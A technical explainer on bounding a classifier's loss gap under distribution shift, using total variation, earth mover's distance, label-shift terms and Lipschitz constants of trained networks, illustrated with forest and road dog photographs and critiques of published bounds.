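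loss gap ≤ min over plans of Σ π(x, x′) · min(M, L · d(x, x′)).

This combined bound is never larger than either of the others. Under the optimal plan for W1, each pair contributes at most L times its distance per unit of probability, so the total is at most L · W1. Under a plan that moves only the excess, the probability that stays put contributes nothing and the rest contributes at most M per unit, so the total is at most M · TV. The combined bound also never exceeds M, because no pair contributes more than M per unit.

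The combined bound can be much smaller than both of the others if a shift includes many small changes and a few large ones. Suppose the road camera has a slightly blurred lens, which moves 90% of the photographs by a distance of 1. The other 10% have mud on the lens, which moves them by 100. Assume that none of the resulting images could have come from the original camera, and that this is the cheapest plan for W1. With M = 1 and L = 0.02:

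| Bound | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1 · 1 | 1 |
| Earth mover's | 0.02 · (0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 100) | 0.218 |
| Combined | 0.9 · 0.02 + 0.1 · 1 | 0.118 |

The combined bound avoids an error in each of the other two. The total variation bound treats every blurred photograph as a possible failure, and the earth mover's bound allows the loss on each muddy photograph to rise by 2, which is impossible when M = 1.

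The combined bound is the tightest possible given only M, L, P and Q. The cost min(M, L · d) is itself a distance between inputs, so duality applies to it. The functions that are 1-Lipschitz for this distance are, up to an added constant, exactly the L-Lipschitz losses between 0 and M, so one of those losses attains the bound. Ding's smoothed version of total variation gives the same bound, because it is the largest gap over the same set of losses.

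In the example with three images, the combined bound with M = 1 is no better than L · W1, because the largest distance is 2, so L · d is at most 0.4 and M has no effect. The proof requires only that no two losses differ by more than M, so we can replace M with the actual range of the loss, 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25. Moving probability directly from grass to tarmac then adds 0.25 per unit instead of 0.4, and the bound becomes 0.3 · 0.25 = 0.075, exactly the true gap. The stepwise plan still gives 0.12, because L · d is at most 0.25 for each of its moves.

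The Lipschitz constant isn't needed to get this exact result, since multiplying TV by the range of the losses, 0.25, also gives 0.075. The range is that small only because each loss in the example is an average over many photographs of one kind. A real classifier usually has a loss close to 0 on some individual photographs and close to M on others, so replacing M by the range would tighten the bound very little.

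The combined bound is useful only if a plan can pair much of P with inputs in Q that are less than M/L away. With M = 1 and L = 0.02, that distance is 50. If every road photograph were more than 50 away from every forest photograph, the bound for every pair in every plan would be M, so the combined bound would also be M, which is vacuous.

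## Labels and what a distance between inputs leaves out

The proof of the earth mover's bound treated the loss as a function of the photograph alone. But a classifier's loss also depends on the label, so a transport plan moves labelled photographs. If it pairs a forest photograph of a dog with a road photograph with no dog, the loss may change a lot even if the two photographs look alike.

We can allow for this by charging for changed labels. Two losses with the same label differ by at most L times the distance between the pictures, and changing the label can't alter the loss by more than M. So every plan that moves the labelled photographs of P to those of Q gives

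loss gap ≤ L · (average distance moved) + M · (probability whose label changes).

The best plan gives a bound of L times an earth mover's distance between the joint distributions of pictures and labels, where changing a label adds M/L to the distance. With M = 1 and L = 0.02, changing a label adds as much as moving the picture by 50. The bound holds no matter how labels depend on pictures, but computing it requires labels for the road photographs.

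The alternative is to measure only the distance between the pictures and assume something about the labels. For total variation, covariate shift is enough. Average the loss on each picture over its possible labels:

ℓ̄(x) = Σ p(y | x) · ℓ(f(x), y).

Under covariate shift the probabilities p(y | x) are the same in both domains, so both expected losses are averages of the same function ℓ̄, which lies between 0 and M. The total variation proof then works as before. The earth mover's proof also requires ℓ̄ to be Lipschitz, and covariate shift doesn't guarantee that.

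### Two similar photographs with different labels

Suppose photographs a and b are only 0.01 apart, but the correct label is "dog" for a and "no dog" for b. P consists entirely of a, and Q entirely of b. The classifier labels every photograph "dog".

Covariate shift holds, because the same labelling rule applies in both domains. If we fix the label "dog", the 0–1 loss is 0 on both photographs, and if we fix "no dog", it is 1 on both. So L = 0 and the bound L · W1 is 0, yet the error rises from 0 to 100%. (The 0–1 loss has a finite L here because the classifier's answer never flips.)

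The averaged loss ℓ̄ rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.01, so its Lipschitz constant is 100. Multiplying by W1 = 0.01 gives 1, which is the true gap.

A bound on ℓ̄'s slope requires a limit on how fast the label probabilities change. Suppose the total variation distance between the label probabilities at x and at x′ is at most K · d(x, x′). Going from x to x′ then changes ℓ̄ by at most L · d(x, x′) because the picture changes, and by at most M · K · d(x, x′) because the label probabilities change. Under covariate shift this gives

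loss gap ≤ (L + M · K) · W1(P, Q).

If each picture has only one correct label, the smallest possible K is 1 divided by the shortest distance between two pictures with different labels. That distance can be short. For example, a dog far from the camera might fill 20 by 20 pixels, or 1,200 color values. If painting it out changes each value by 0.3, the distance between the two versions is 0.3 · √1,200, or about 10.4. If both versions can occur, K is at least 0.096. With M = 1 and L = 0.02, the factor in front of W1 is then at least 0.116, almost six times L.

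Anjidani and colleagues overlook this in their proofs. They assume that the loss is Lipschitz in the picture for every fixed label, and conclude that ℓ̄ has the same Lipschitz constant because the property is "preserved under expectation". This conclusion would hold if the label probabilities were the same for every picture. With a clipped cross-entropy loss, the two-photograph example satisfies their assumptions but violates their earth mover's bound on the effect of covariate shift. Their finite-sample lemma contains the same step.

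Assuming a limit K and adding M · K to the constant fixes the mistake, but makes the bound larger. A variant of their method bounds the effect of the shift on the new model with maximum mean discrepancy, another distance between distributions. This term avoids the problem by assuming directly that ℓ̄ is smooth. For the old model, the variant still uses the earth mover's distance between the two samples by default, so it relies on the faulty lemma. The correlations they measured don't depend on the proof.

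### Label terms in the published bounds

In the theorem of Ben-David and co-authors, as Feng and Tian present it, the label term is

E_P |f_P(x) − f_Q(x)|,

where f_P and f_Q are the correct labelling rules for forests and roads, with 1 for "dog" and 0 for "no dog". It is the share of forest photographs on which the two rules disagree. Under covariate shift it is 0. Otherwise, measuring it requires labels from both rules for the same photographs.

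Zhao and co-authors (2019) average the disagreement over either forest or road photographs and use the smaller result. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, object that both averages can be undefined. If no forest photograph looks like a road photograph, the forest distribution doesn't determine f_P on road photographs, so we could give it any value there. More forest data wouldn't determine those values, but the people who labelled the forest photographs could do so by labelling some road photographs.

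A further problem is that the bound of Zhao and co-authors, as Chen and Xia restate it, supposedly holds for any set of classifiers but fails for some. It replaces total variation with a smaller distance, based on events where two available classifiers disagree by more than some threshold. Suppose each available classifier gives the same answer on every input. Any two of them then disagree equally on a and b, so the distance is 0. The label term is also 0, so the bound wrongly limits the error on b to 0. The inequality does hold if both labelling rules are among the available classifiers.

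The 2010 paper by Ben-David and co-authors also has a bound that doesn't compare labelling rules. Let h* be the available classifier with the smallest sum of source and target errors, and call this sum λ. Feng and Tian's proof for a classifier h goes roughly as follows:

- If h is wrong on a road photograph, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So h's road error is at most h*'s road error plus their rate of disagreement on roads.
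- The rate of disagreement on roads exceeds the rate in forests by at most the distance between the domains.
- If h and h* disagree on a forest photograph, one of them is wrong. So their rate of disagreement in forests is at most the sum of their forest errors.

Together these give

target error ≤ source error + distance + λ.

The bound can be higher than the target error even without a shift. If h has a 5% error and h* has a 2% error in both domains, λ is 4% and the bound is 9%.

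Feng and Tian point out that unlabelled data is enough to estimate the distance, but estimating λ takes labelled data. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, consider a learner with unlimited samples under covariate shift. The learner knows both input distributions exactly, but knows the labelling rule only for inputs that can occur in the source. If no forest photograph is also a road photograph, every labelling of the road photographs remains possible.

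Dong and colleagues therefore start from a probability distribution over possible pairs of domains and labelling rules, and study the average error instead of the worst case. The remaining uncertainty about the target labels sets a lower limit on the error of any learner. This limit can show that a problem is hard, but it depends on the distribution they start from.

### Versions based on transport

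The argument with λ also works for the earth mover's distance. Suppose each available classifier gives a probability of "dog" with Lipschitz constant at most L_h, and the loss is the absolute difference between this probability and the correct label. The difference |h(x) − h*(x)| has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2L_h, so

target loss ≤ source loss + 2L_h · W1(P, Q) + λ,

with λ now a sum of expected losses. Redko, Habrard and Sebban (2017) and Shen and co-authors (2018) proved bounds of this kind, under somewhat different conditions. We can estimate W1 from unlabelled photographs, but λ still requires target labels.

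Courty and co-authors (2017) use a joint distance and replace the missing target labels with the model's own predictions. The distance can then be computed, but it doesn't measure whether the predictions are right. In the two-photograph example, the classifier labels b a dog, so the joint distance is only 0.01 even though every prediction on Q is wrong. Their theorem therefore also includes the source and target errors of a reference classifier, and a condition called probabilistic Lipschitzness. This condition allows labels to change too fast within some pairs in a transport plan, as long as those pairs carry little probability.

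The same idea gives a simple extension of the earth mover's bound. If ℓ̄ changes by at most L times the distance for all pairs in the best plan except a share φ of the probability, then under covariate shift

loss gap ≤ L · W1(P, Q) + M · φ.

With L = 0.02, W1 = 3, M = 1 and φ = 0.05, the bound is 0.11. Checking that φ is 0.05 requires labels for both members of the pairs.

All these corrections give the right answer for the two photographs, where the bound has to be at least 1:

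| Correction | Bound on the loss gap | Part that requires target labels |
|---|---|---|
| Charge for changed labels | 0 + 1 | The joint distance |
| Limit K on the change in label probabilities | (0 + 100) · 0.01 | K |
| Difference between labelling rules, plus TV | 0 + 1 | The difference between the rules |
| λ, with only constant classifiers available | 0 + 1 | λ |
| Share φ of pairs that break the condition | 0 + 1 | φ |

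The source error requires only source labels, and the Lipschitz constants of the model and the loss require no data from either domain.

### When the inputs match and the labels don't

A feature map that makes the two domains look the same removes the distance from the bound, but it can make performance on the target much worse, as an example from Zhao and co-authors shows. The inputs are single numbers, spread evenly between −1 and 0 in the source and between 1 and 2 in the target. The labels are again "dog" and "no dog". In the source, the dogs are the numbers above −0.5, and in the target they are the numbers below 1.5. A classifier that labels only the numbers between −0.5 and 1.5 as "dog" is always right in both domains, so λ can be 0.

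Suppose the feature map adds 1 to each source input and subtracts 1 from each target input. Both domains become uniform between 0 and 1, so TV and W1 are both 0. But the dogs are above 0.5 in the source and below 0.5 in the target. Any classifier that uses this feature is wrong on the target at exactly the values where it is right on the source, so its two error rates add up to 100%. A classifier with no source errors would therefore be wrong on every target input.

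The feature map has reduced the distance to 0 and raised λ from 0 to 1. Covariate shift holds for the original inputs but not for the features, and unlabelled features would not reveal this problem.

Matching the inputs also does harm if the two domains have different proportions of dogs. Suppose 50% of forest photographs and 20% of road photographs contain a dog. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, the classifier predicts "dog" with the same probability r in both. Its error is at least |r − 0.5| in forests and at least |r − 0.2| on roads, so the two errors add up to at least 0.3. Zhao and co-authors prove a more general lower bound based on the difference in label frequencies.

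### Measuring input shift and label shift together

Chen and Xia avoid the undefined labelling rules by comparing labels on different photographs. They begin with a transport plan between the inputs that minimises

average distance + β · relative entropy.

The relative entropy is 0 if the plan pairs inputs at random, and it grows as the pairing becomes more specific. The minimum is the entropic optimal transport cost, W_β, which equals W1 when β = 0. Any positive β makes the best plan unique. The label shift S is the earth mover's distance between the label distributions of the two inputs in a pair, averaged over all pairs in that plan.

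Their bound is

target loss ≤ source loss + L_h · L_out · W_β + L_lab · S,

where L_out and L_lab limit how fast the loss changes with the model's output and with the label. To prove it, they pair inputs by the plan above and then pair the labels as cheaply as possible within each pair of inputs. The result is a plan for labelled photographs, so the bound is a joint bound with separate charges for moving pictures and changing labels. It doesn't assume covariate shift or a limit on K.

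The constants can be large. For cross-entropy with two labels and predicted probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, L_out is 100 and L_lab is about 4.6.

For the two photographs and the absolute loss, S = 1 and the bound is 1, as it should be. S is also 1 after the feature map in the example of Zhao and co-authors, if β = 0. The labelling rule for the two photographs never changes, and S is 1 because the plan pairs photographs with different labels. It is therefore misleading for Chen and Xia to call S a measure of concept shift, which means a change in the labelling rule.

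Estimating S requires labelled samples from both domains. Anyone who has them can measure the target error directly, so the bound is more useful for dividing a known failure into input shift and label shift than for predicting one.

Estimating W_β is difficult in high dimensions because even two samples from the same distribution lie some distance apart. For small β, this distance shrinks only like N^(−1/d) for N samples in d dimensions, so halving it in 20 dimensions takes about a million times as much data. Chen and Xia split each sample in half, measure the distances within and between domains, and use the within-domain distances to correct the between-domain distance. The corrected estimate can fall below the true distance, so the computed bound is no longer guaranteed to hold. Their convergence theorem for this estimate covers β = 0, but their theorem for S requires β > 0 and a limit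 on K, so the two theorems never apply to the same calculation.

The method was tested on 9,000 mutations from 180 enzyme families, taken from a contest to predict the temperature at which mutated enzymes change state. A small network was trained on the largest family, and a bound was computed for each of the other 179 using 20 input features. The bounds were mostly close to the measured errors.

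A later paper by the same researchers, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, repeated the test with 60 source families and 120 target families and attributed the poor generalisation to a large label shift. It also tested image classifiers, measuring distances between their features so that the bound needed L_h only for the last layer. On handwritten digits whose colours changed between domains, the bound followed the test error closely during training. On PACS, a collection of 9,991 images of objects in different artistic styles, the bound was looser but still rose and fell with the error.

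## How large the Lipschitz constant of a trained network is

The examples so far used an invented value, L = 0.02. Real networks have much larger constants. L depends partly on the loss, so we need to choose the loss first.

### Choosing a loss

The 0–1 loss is unsuitable because it jumps wherever the predicted label flips. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) describes the slope there as infinite. Stored photographs have pixel values in steps of 1/255, so strictly speaking the jump occurs over a distance of 1/255 and L is 255, but even then the bound is vacuous once W1 reaches 0.004.

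The usual replacement is the ramp loss. A network computes a score for each label and picks the label with the highest score. Let the margin m be the score of the right label minus the highest other score, so that m is negative when the network is wrong. For a chosen width γ,

ramp loss = min(1, max(0, 1 − m/γ)).

The loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer with a margin of at least γ, and somewhere in between for a right answer with a smaller margin. It is never below the 0–1 loss, so a limit on the expected ramp loss also limits the error rate. If the margin has Lipschitz constant L_m, the ramp loss has a constant of at most L_m/γ, and therefore

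road error ≤ forest ramp loss + (L_m/γ) · W1.

A narrower ramp is closer to the true error rate but steeper. Suppose L_m = 0.1 and W1 = 3, with invented values for the forest ramp loss:

| Width γ | Forest ramp loss | L | L · W1 | Limit on road error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.26 |

A network's Lipschitz constant means little unless we also know the size of its margins. Multiplying every score by 10 changes none of the answers but multiplies both L_m and the margins by 10. Similarly, dividing any network's scores by its constant gives it a constant of 1, as Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) mention in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*.

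Clipped cross-entropy also has a finite constant. Anjidani and colleagues note that cross-entropy changes at most √2 times as fast as the scores. But with two labels, the cross-entropy of a wrong answer is at least log 2, or about 0.69. The error rate is therefore at most the expected cross-entropy divided by log 2, so an upper bound of log 2 or more on the expected cross-entropy doesn't restrict the error rate, even if M is 20.

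### Upper limits from the weights

In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) prove that computing L exactly is NP-hard even for a two-layer network. No known algorithm is fast in every case, and probably none exists, so people compute an upper bound instead.

The simplest upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of the spectral norms of its layers' weight matrices. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Between these matrices, most networks apply a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and never increases the distance between two vectors. The scores therefore can't change faster than the product of the spectral norms allows.

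The product of the layers' norms equals the network's Lipschitz constant only if every layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layer stretched most. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave positive numbers unchanged, so their Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product of their norms is 4. With ten such pairs, the constant is still 1, but the product is about a million.

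Scaman and Virmaux measured this on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. They also computed a tighter limit by analysing neighbouring layers in pairs, and ran a random search for the steepest slope.

| Layers | Product of norms | Limit from pairs of layers | Steepest slope found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 174 | 86 | 25.5 |
| 5 | 790 | 335 | 22.2 |
| 7 | 12,141 | 3,629 | 43.6 |
| 10 | 4,500,000 | 820,000 | 107.8 |

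With ten layers, the product is about 42,000 times the steepest slope found. The true constant could be anywhere between the two, but a further experiment suggests that the gap is mostly due to the product overestimating the constant. For networks with only two input numbers, a fine grid search gives nearly the exact constant. One such network with ten layers had a constant of about 17, while the product was 19,248.

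For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the product was 36 million and the limit from pairs was 5.45 million. The second figure isn't strictly guaranteed, because for large networks the method uses an approximate search and only the 200 largest stretching factors in each layer.

Semidefinite programming, a type of convex optimisation, gives a tighter bound that is still valid. It computes the smallest constant that the method can guarantee from the weights of all the layers together and the fact that the slope of a ReLU always lies between 0 and 1. The program grows with the network, so solving it takes a lot of computation. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, avoided tighter estimates because the computation required would have restricted the study to small datasets of digits or tiny photographs.

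### Lower limits from observed slopes

Khromov and Singh instead measured the slope of a network's scores at many images and took the largest value. For ResNet50, a standard image classifier, they used 200,000 ImageNet photographs. The product of norms was about 40 orders of magnitude higher than the largest slope. The product was already around 10²⁷ before training.

They argue that the true constant near real images is close to the largest observed slope. To check this on a smaller network, they took the 1,000 images with the steepest slopes and blended them in random proportions. The slopes at the blends were higher by less than a factor of two. In a two-dimensional example, the largest slope was 136 at the training points and 144 at a million points spread over the whole space, while the product was 389.

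This is good evidence about the region near the data, but an observed slope still can't replace L in a guarantee.

Slopes of the loss can be even more misleading than slopes of the scores, because the ramp loss is flat at every photograph whose margin is negative or larger than γ. If only 0.5% of the held-out photographs have margins between 0 and γ, the 99th-percentile slope that Anjidani and colleagues use in place of L is 0, and the formula would give a bound of 0 on the loss gap for any shift.

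### Transformers

Many current image and language models are transformers, which use self-attention to replace each part of the input (a token) with a weighted average of all the parts. The weights depend on products of tokens, so the slope increases with the size of the input. For example, take three tokens t, −t and q, and weight each in proportion to the exponential of its product with q. Near q = 0, the average changes (1 + 2t²)/3 times as fast as q, which is 67 times as fast for t = 10 and 267 times for t = 20.

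Self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, a result that *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) credits to Kim and co-authors. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) adds that the constant is finite if the inputs are bounded, as pixel values are. In *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025) derive a tighter bound that holds near a given input and depends on how the attention weights are spread. But this local bound can't be applied to a transport plan that moves the input a long way.

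Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers with 145 million parameters to predict text, and kept the weights small enough to guarantee a limit on the constant throughout. To match the 39.4% accuracy of an ordinary transformer, they had to let this limit rise to 10²⁶⁴. The limit is probably very loose, because over a batch of 393,000 tokens no value inside the network exceeded 160. (In the ordinary transformer, the largest was 148,480.)

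### What adversarial examples imply

A better method could lower these upper limits, but never below the true L. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail, show that the true L is itself too large.

Suppose that altering one photograph by a distance r takes the loss from 0 to M. Then L is at least M/r, so

L · W1 ≥ M · W1/r,

and the bound is vacuous whenever W1 ≥ r. A single photograph is enough, because L has to cover every pair of inputs.

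Vepakomma's notes describe a photograph of a hog that a network recognised with about 99.6% confidence. After a change too faint to see, about 1/64 of the photograph's norm (its distance from a black image), the network no longer labelled it a hog. At 99.6% confidence, the original photograph's margin is at least log(0.996/0.004), or about 5.5, so the change raises the ramp loss from 0 to 1 for any width γ up to 5.5.

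In pixel units, a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with a root-mean-square value of 0.5 has a norm of about 194, so r is about 3. L is then at least 0.33, more than 16 times the invented value of 0.02. The invisible brightness change from earlier, 0.6 on the scale from 0 to 255, would move every photograph by about 0.9, and the bound would allow the error rate to rise by 30 percentage points.

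The notes also explain why such a small change can be enough. The network's last hidden layer turns the photograph into 2,048 numbers, with a norm of about 45. In the notes' simplified model, 99.6% confidence requires a component of only about 2.8 in the "hog" direction, which is 1/16 of the norm. If we scale the photograph to have the same norm, a change of 1/64 can cancel this component as long as the network stretches it by a factor of four in the right direction. (The notes give a factor of about 2.5, because they set the square of the component to 3 instead of the component itself.)

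### Counting only photographs that occur

The Lipschitz constant doesn't have to account for that altered hog if no forest or road camera will ever produce it. The proof of the earth mover's bound compares losses only at the two ends of each move, which are always a forest photograph and a road photograph. The Lipschitz condition therefore only has to hold for such pairs, and the smaller constant for these pairs still gives a valid bound.

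This smaller constant depends on how much the loss differs between two photographs, divided by the distance between them. The slopes at the photographs are not enough to find it. If the loss were 0 on and near all forest photographs, and 1 on and near all road photographs, its slope would be 0 at every photograph, but the loss gap would still be 1.

Suppose a forest photograph and a road photograph are a distance s apart, and the classifier confidently gives them different labels. If we fix the label at the classifier's answer for the forest photograph, the loss rises from 0 to 1 between them, so even the smaller constant is at least 1/s. The bound is therefore vacuous unless W1, which is an average distance, is below the smallest such s. (Considering only labels that actually occur could lower the constant further, but this would require labels for the road photographs.)

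In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart the classes are in four image collections. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel value. Within the training data, the closest pair with different labels was 0.212 apart in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, and 0.180 apart in a subset of ImageNet. In all four collections, the smallest distance was at least three times the size of a typical adversarial change.

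If photographs with different labels are always at least 2r apart, an accurate classifier with a moderate constant must exist. Yang and colleagues construct one. For two labels, let

f(x) = (distance to the nearest "no dog" − distance to the nearest "dog") / 2r.

Neither distance can change by more than the photograph does, so f has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. Since f is at least 1 on every dog photograph and at most −1 on all the others, its sign always gives the right label. They conclude that accurate classifiers don't have to be vulnerable to small changes, and that current training methods cause the vulnerability.

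But even with this ideal classifier, the bound is still vacuous for forests and roads. With the separation of the ImageNet subset, r is 0.09. If we use f as the margin for "dog", −f as the margin for "no dog", and a ramp of width 1, we can guarantee only that L is at most about 11. The bound is then vacuous once the largest pixel difference between paired photographs averages 0.09, and two unrelated photographs nearly always differ by more than that.

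Samples alone also cannot establish the separation. The smallest distance in a sample can fall but never rise as photographs are added, and the next photograph might be almost identical to an old one with a different label. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples and not whole distributions. They also removed a few images before reporting some of the minimum distances. In a collection of house numbers, for example, they removed three of 73,257 training images, including a duplicated image with two different labels. With those duplicates included, the separation is 0, and no classifier with a finite Lipschitz constant can fit every label.

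Rare exceptions would add only M · φ to the bound, as before, where φ is their share. But to put an upper bound on φ, we would need to know which photographs the plan pairs in the full populations.

### Networks built to have a small constant

Another approach is to train a network so that its constant stays small. The University of Pennsylvania lecture divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm after every training step, which keeps the product of norms at 1. Newhouse and colleagues also tried a gentler method that reduces only the largest stretching factors of each matrix. (Randomized smoothing, which averages a model's answers over noisy copies of the input, limits the slope without restricting the weights.)

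Keeping the Lipschitz constant small can greatly reduce accuracy. When Newhouse and colleagues limited it to 10, their 145-million-parameter transformer predicted the next token correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary transformer. Another version reached 36.5%, but its limit was 10¹¹⁰. The limit did much less harm on an easier task. A transformer with a limit below 2 reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text and had a lower loss than a larger standard model, although they warn that the standard model may not have been carefully tuned.

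They also trained two small networks on CIFAR-10 that both reached about 45% accuracy, with Lipschitz limits of 15.2 and 7,618.8. The network with the smaller limit was harder to fool with adversarial changes. But 45% is poor for CIFAR-10, and the constant is still too large for the bound to be useful under most shifts. These limits use root-mean-square sizes, so with 3,072 input numbers and 10 scores, 15.2 corresponds to a Euclidean constant of 15.2 · √(10/3,072), or about 0.87. A margin can change √2 times as fast as the scores, so a ramp of width 1 has a guaranteed L of about 1.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing each by about 4/255 makes the bound vacuous.

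Limited training data is part of the difficulty. Yang and colleagues found that the training methods that gave the smoothest classifiers also left large gaps between training and test accuracy. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, narrowed the gaps. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also finds that robust classifiers have trouble generalising, and emphasises the importance of the amount of training data.

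Even with more data, a classifier could not have an arbitrarily small L, because some small changes to an image should change its label. In the earlier example of a distant dog that fills 20 by 20 pixels, painting out the dog moves the photograph by about 10.4. A classifier that confidently labels both versions correctly must have an L of at least 1/10.4, or 0.096. To guarantee that its error rises by no more than 5 percentage points, W1 can be at most about 0.5, which is equivalent to changing every pixel value by a third of one brightness level.

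## Pixel distances between forest and road photographs

W1, the other factor in the earth mover's bound, is also large for photographs if the ground distance is the Euclidean distance between pixel values. A rough calculation with assumed differences per pixel value shows how large.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If the root-mean-square difference between two photographs' numbers is δ, the Euclidean distance between them is δ · √150,528, or about 388δ. Suppose δ is 0.3 for unrelated photographs, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is plausible, since independent values with a standard deviation of 60 grey levels out of 255 would have a root-mean-square difference of √2 · 60/255, or about 0.33. Two unrelated photographs are then about 116 apart.

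A transport plan can pair photographs by similarity rather than at random. Suppose it pairs each forest photograph with a road photograph that has exactly the same dog in the same place, and the dog fills a fifth of the frame. The background contains 120,422 numbers, so the distance between the two photographs is 0.3 · √120,422, or about 104. If no other plan gives a smaller average distance, W1 is also about 104.

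With L = 1 and M = 1, the bound on the loss gap is 104, although the error rate can't rise by more than 1. L = 1 isn't pessimistic, since even the CIFAR-10 network that Newhouse and colleagues built to have a small constant is only guaranteed to have one below about 1.2. The bound is about 2 with L = 0.02, and 10 with L = 0.096, the smallest constant that lets a classifier detect the distant dog confidently. The combined bound is also vacuous for L = 1, because the photographs in every forest-road pair are more than M/L = 1 apart.

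With L = 1, the bound falls below 1 only if the average change per value is less than 1/388, or about 0.0026, which is two thirds of one grey level. The bound limits the rise in error to 5 percentage points only if the average change is at most about a thirtieth of a grey level.

A better plan might pair photographs with closer backgrounds, such as a forest clearing with a grassy roadside. But this can only help so much, because the average of all the values in a photograph, multiplied by 388, is a 1-Lipschitz function. By duality, W1 is therefore at least 388 times the difference in average brightness between the two domains. If road photographs are brighter by 0.05 on average, W1 is at least 19.

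Changing the units doesn't tighten the bound either. If we measured distance by the root-mean-square difference, W1 would be 388 times smaller but L would be 388 times larger, so their product would stay the same.

### Why the background counts so much

Euclidean distance weights every pixel equally, and the bound multiplies this distance by the loss's steepest slope in any direction. The product is how much the loss would change if the entire background changed in the direction to which the classifier is most sensitive.

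The bound can greatly overstate the effect of a change in pixels, as a linear classifier shows. Suppose the classifier's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, with a Lipschitz constant of 1. If a photograph changes by a distance s, at an angle θ to the most sensitive direction, the score changes by s · cos θ. The bound allows for cos θ = 1, where a distance of 104 changes the score by 104. For a random direction in 150,528 dimensions, cos θ is typically about 1/388 in size, so the same distance would change the score by about 0.27. This figure is only a rough guide, because real backgrounds don't vary in random directions and training can make a network sensitive to the ways photographs usually differ.

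If we knew that the loss depended only on the dog, we could leave out the background. For simplicity, suppose the dog always occupies the same fifth of the frame, and that the correct label depends on this crop in the same way in both domains. The proof of the earth mover's bound then works for the crops alone:

loss gap ≤ L · W1(forest crops, road crops).

The new bound is never larger than the original, because cropping two photographs can't increase the distance between them. If the matched dogs are identical, the new bound is 0. If they differ by 0.01 per value, the distance between the crops is 0.01 · √30,106, or about 1.7. With L = 0.02, the bound is then about 0.035, compared with 2.1 for whole photographs.

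A more realistic classifier is slightly sensitive to the background. Let L_dog and L_back limit how fast the loss changes with each part of the photograph. Changing the dog first and the background second gives

loss gap ≤ average of (L_dog · dog distance + L_back · background distance).

With L_dog = 0.02 and L_back = 0.0005, this is 0.035 + 0.052 = 0.087, which is a useful limit.

It is hard to prove that L_back is so small. Two backgrounds can be at most √120,422, or about 347, apart, so L_back = 0.0005 means that no change of background can alter the loss by more than about 0.17. Like L, this constant has to hold even for static and adversarial patterns.

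### Harmless changes can be larger than important ones

Pixel distance is also misleading for changes to the camera. Adding 0.1 to every value makes a photograph somewhat brighter and moves it by 39 without changing its label. Painting out the distant dog reverses the label but moves the photograph by 10.4, so the brightness change is almost four times as large.

Moving the camera slightly has a similar effect. If the picture shifts sideways by one pixel, each pixel takes its neighbour's value. With the spread of values assumed above and a correlation of ρ between neighbours, the distance is 116 · √(1 − ρ), which is 26 even for ρ = 0.95.

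| Change to the photograph | Values affected | Difference per value | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painting out a distant dog | 1,200 | 0.3 | 10 |
| Moving everything by one pixel | 150,528 | 0.067 | 26 |
| Brightening everything | 150,528 | 0.1 | 39 |
| Replacing the background | 120,422 | 0.3 | 104 |

In *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) altered some ImageNet photographs so slightly that a person would consider the result nearly the same picture. For each one, they found a completely different ImageNet photograph that was closer to the original in Euclidean distance than the altered version was. Anjidani and colleagues call transport between raw pixels "semantically meaningless" and often computationally unstable, and measure distances between a network's features instead.

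Large pixel changes can also leave a model's output usable. In *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, Sikar and Garcez (2024) tested a network that steers a simulated car. They added the same number of grey levels to every pixel value and compared the network's steering with that of a conventional controller. The limit for safe steering was between 40 and 80 levels, and at 120 the network clearly no longer steered. Adding 40 levels to their 160 by 120 pixel frames is a distance of 38, or slightly less if some pixels are already near the maximum.

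Sikar and Garcez measured the shift by comparing brightness histograms, which record how many pixels have each value but not where they are. The histograms of two different frames from the same road overlapped by 83%. With a brightness shift of 40 levels, the overlap fell to 63%. Because histograms ignore position, they make two views of one road look similar, but they can't support a bound on the loss. Scrambling all the pixels of a photograph leaves its histogram unchanged, yet few classifiers would still recognise what the photograph showed.

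### When the background matters to the classifier

For a classifier that relies on the background, a distance of 104 may not overstate the shift. Suppose the background of every forest photograph averages 0.6, and the road photographs are the same pictures with every background value lowered by 0.3. Each photograph then moves by 104. No transport plan can achieve a smaller average distance, because 347 times the average background value is a 1-Lipschitz function that also changes by 104.

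Suppose a classifier recognises dogs by their bright surroundings, and its loss rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the average background value falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The loss has a Lipschitz constant of only 1/104, or about 0.0096, so the bound is 1, which equals the loss gap.

Another classifier's loss might have the same Lipschitz constant but depend only on the dog. Its loss gap would be 0, but L and W1 are unchanged, so the bound is still 1. To give the two classifiers different bounds, we would need to know which parts of the photograph each one uses. Tests that change the background can provide evidence of this, but W1 can't, because it depends only on the photographs.

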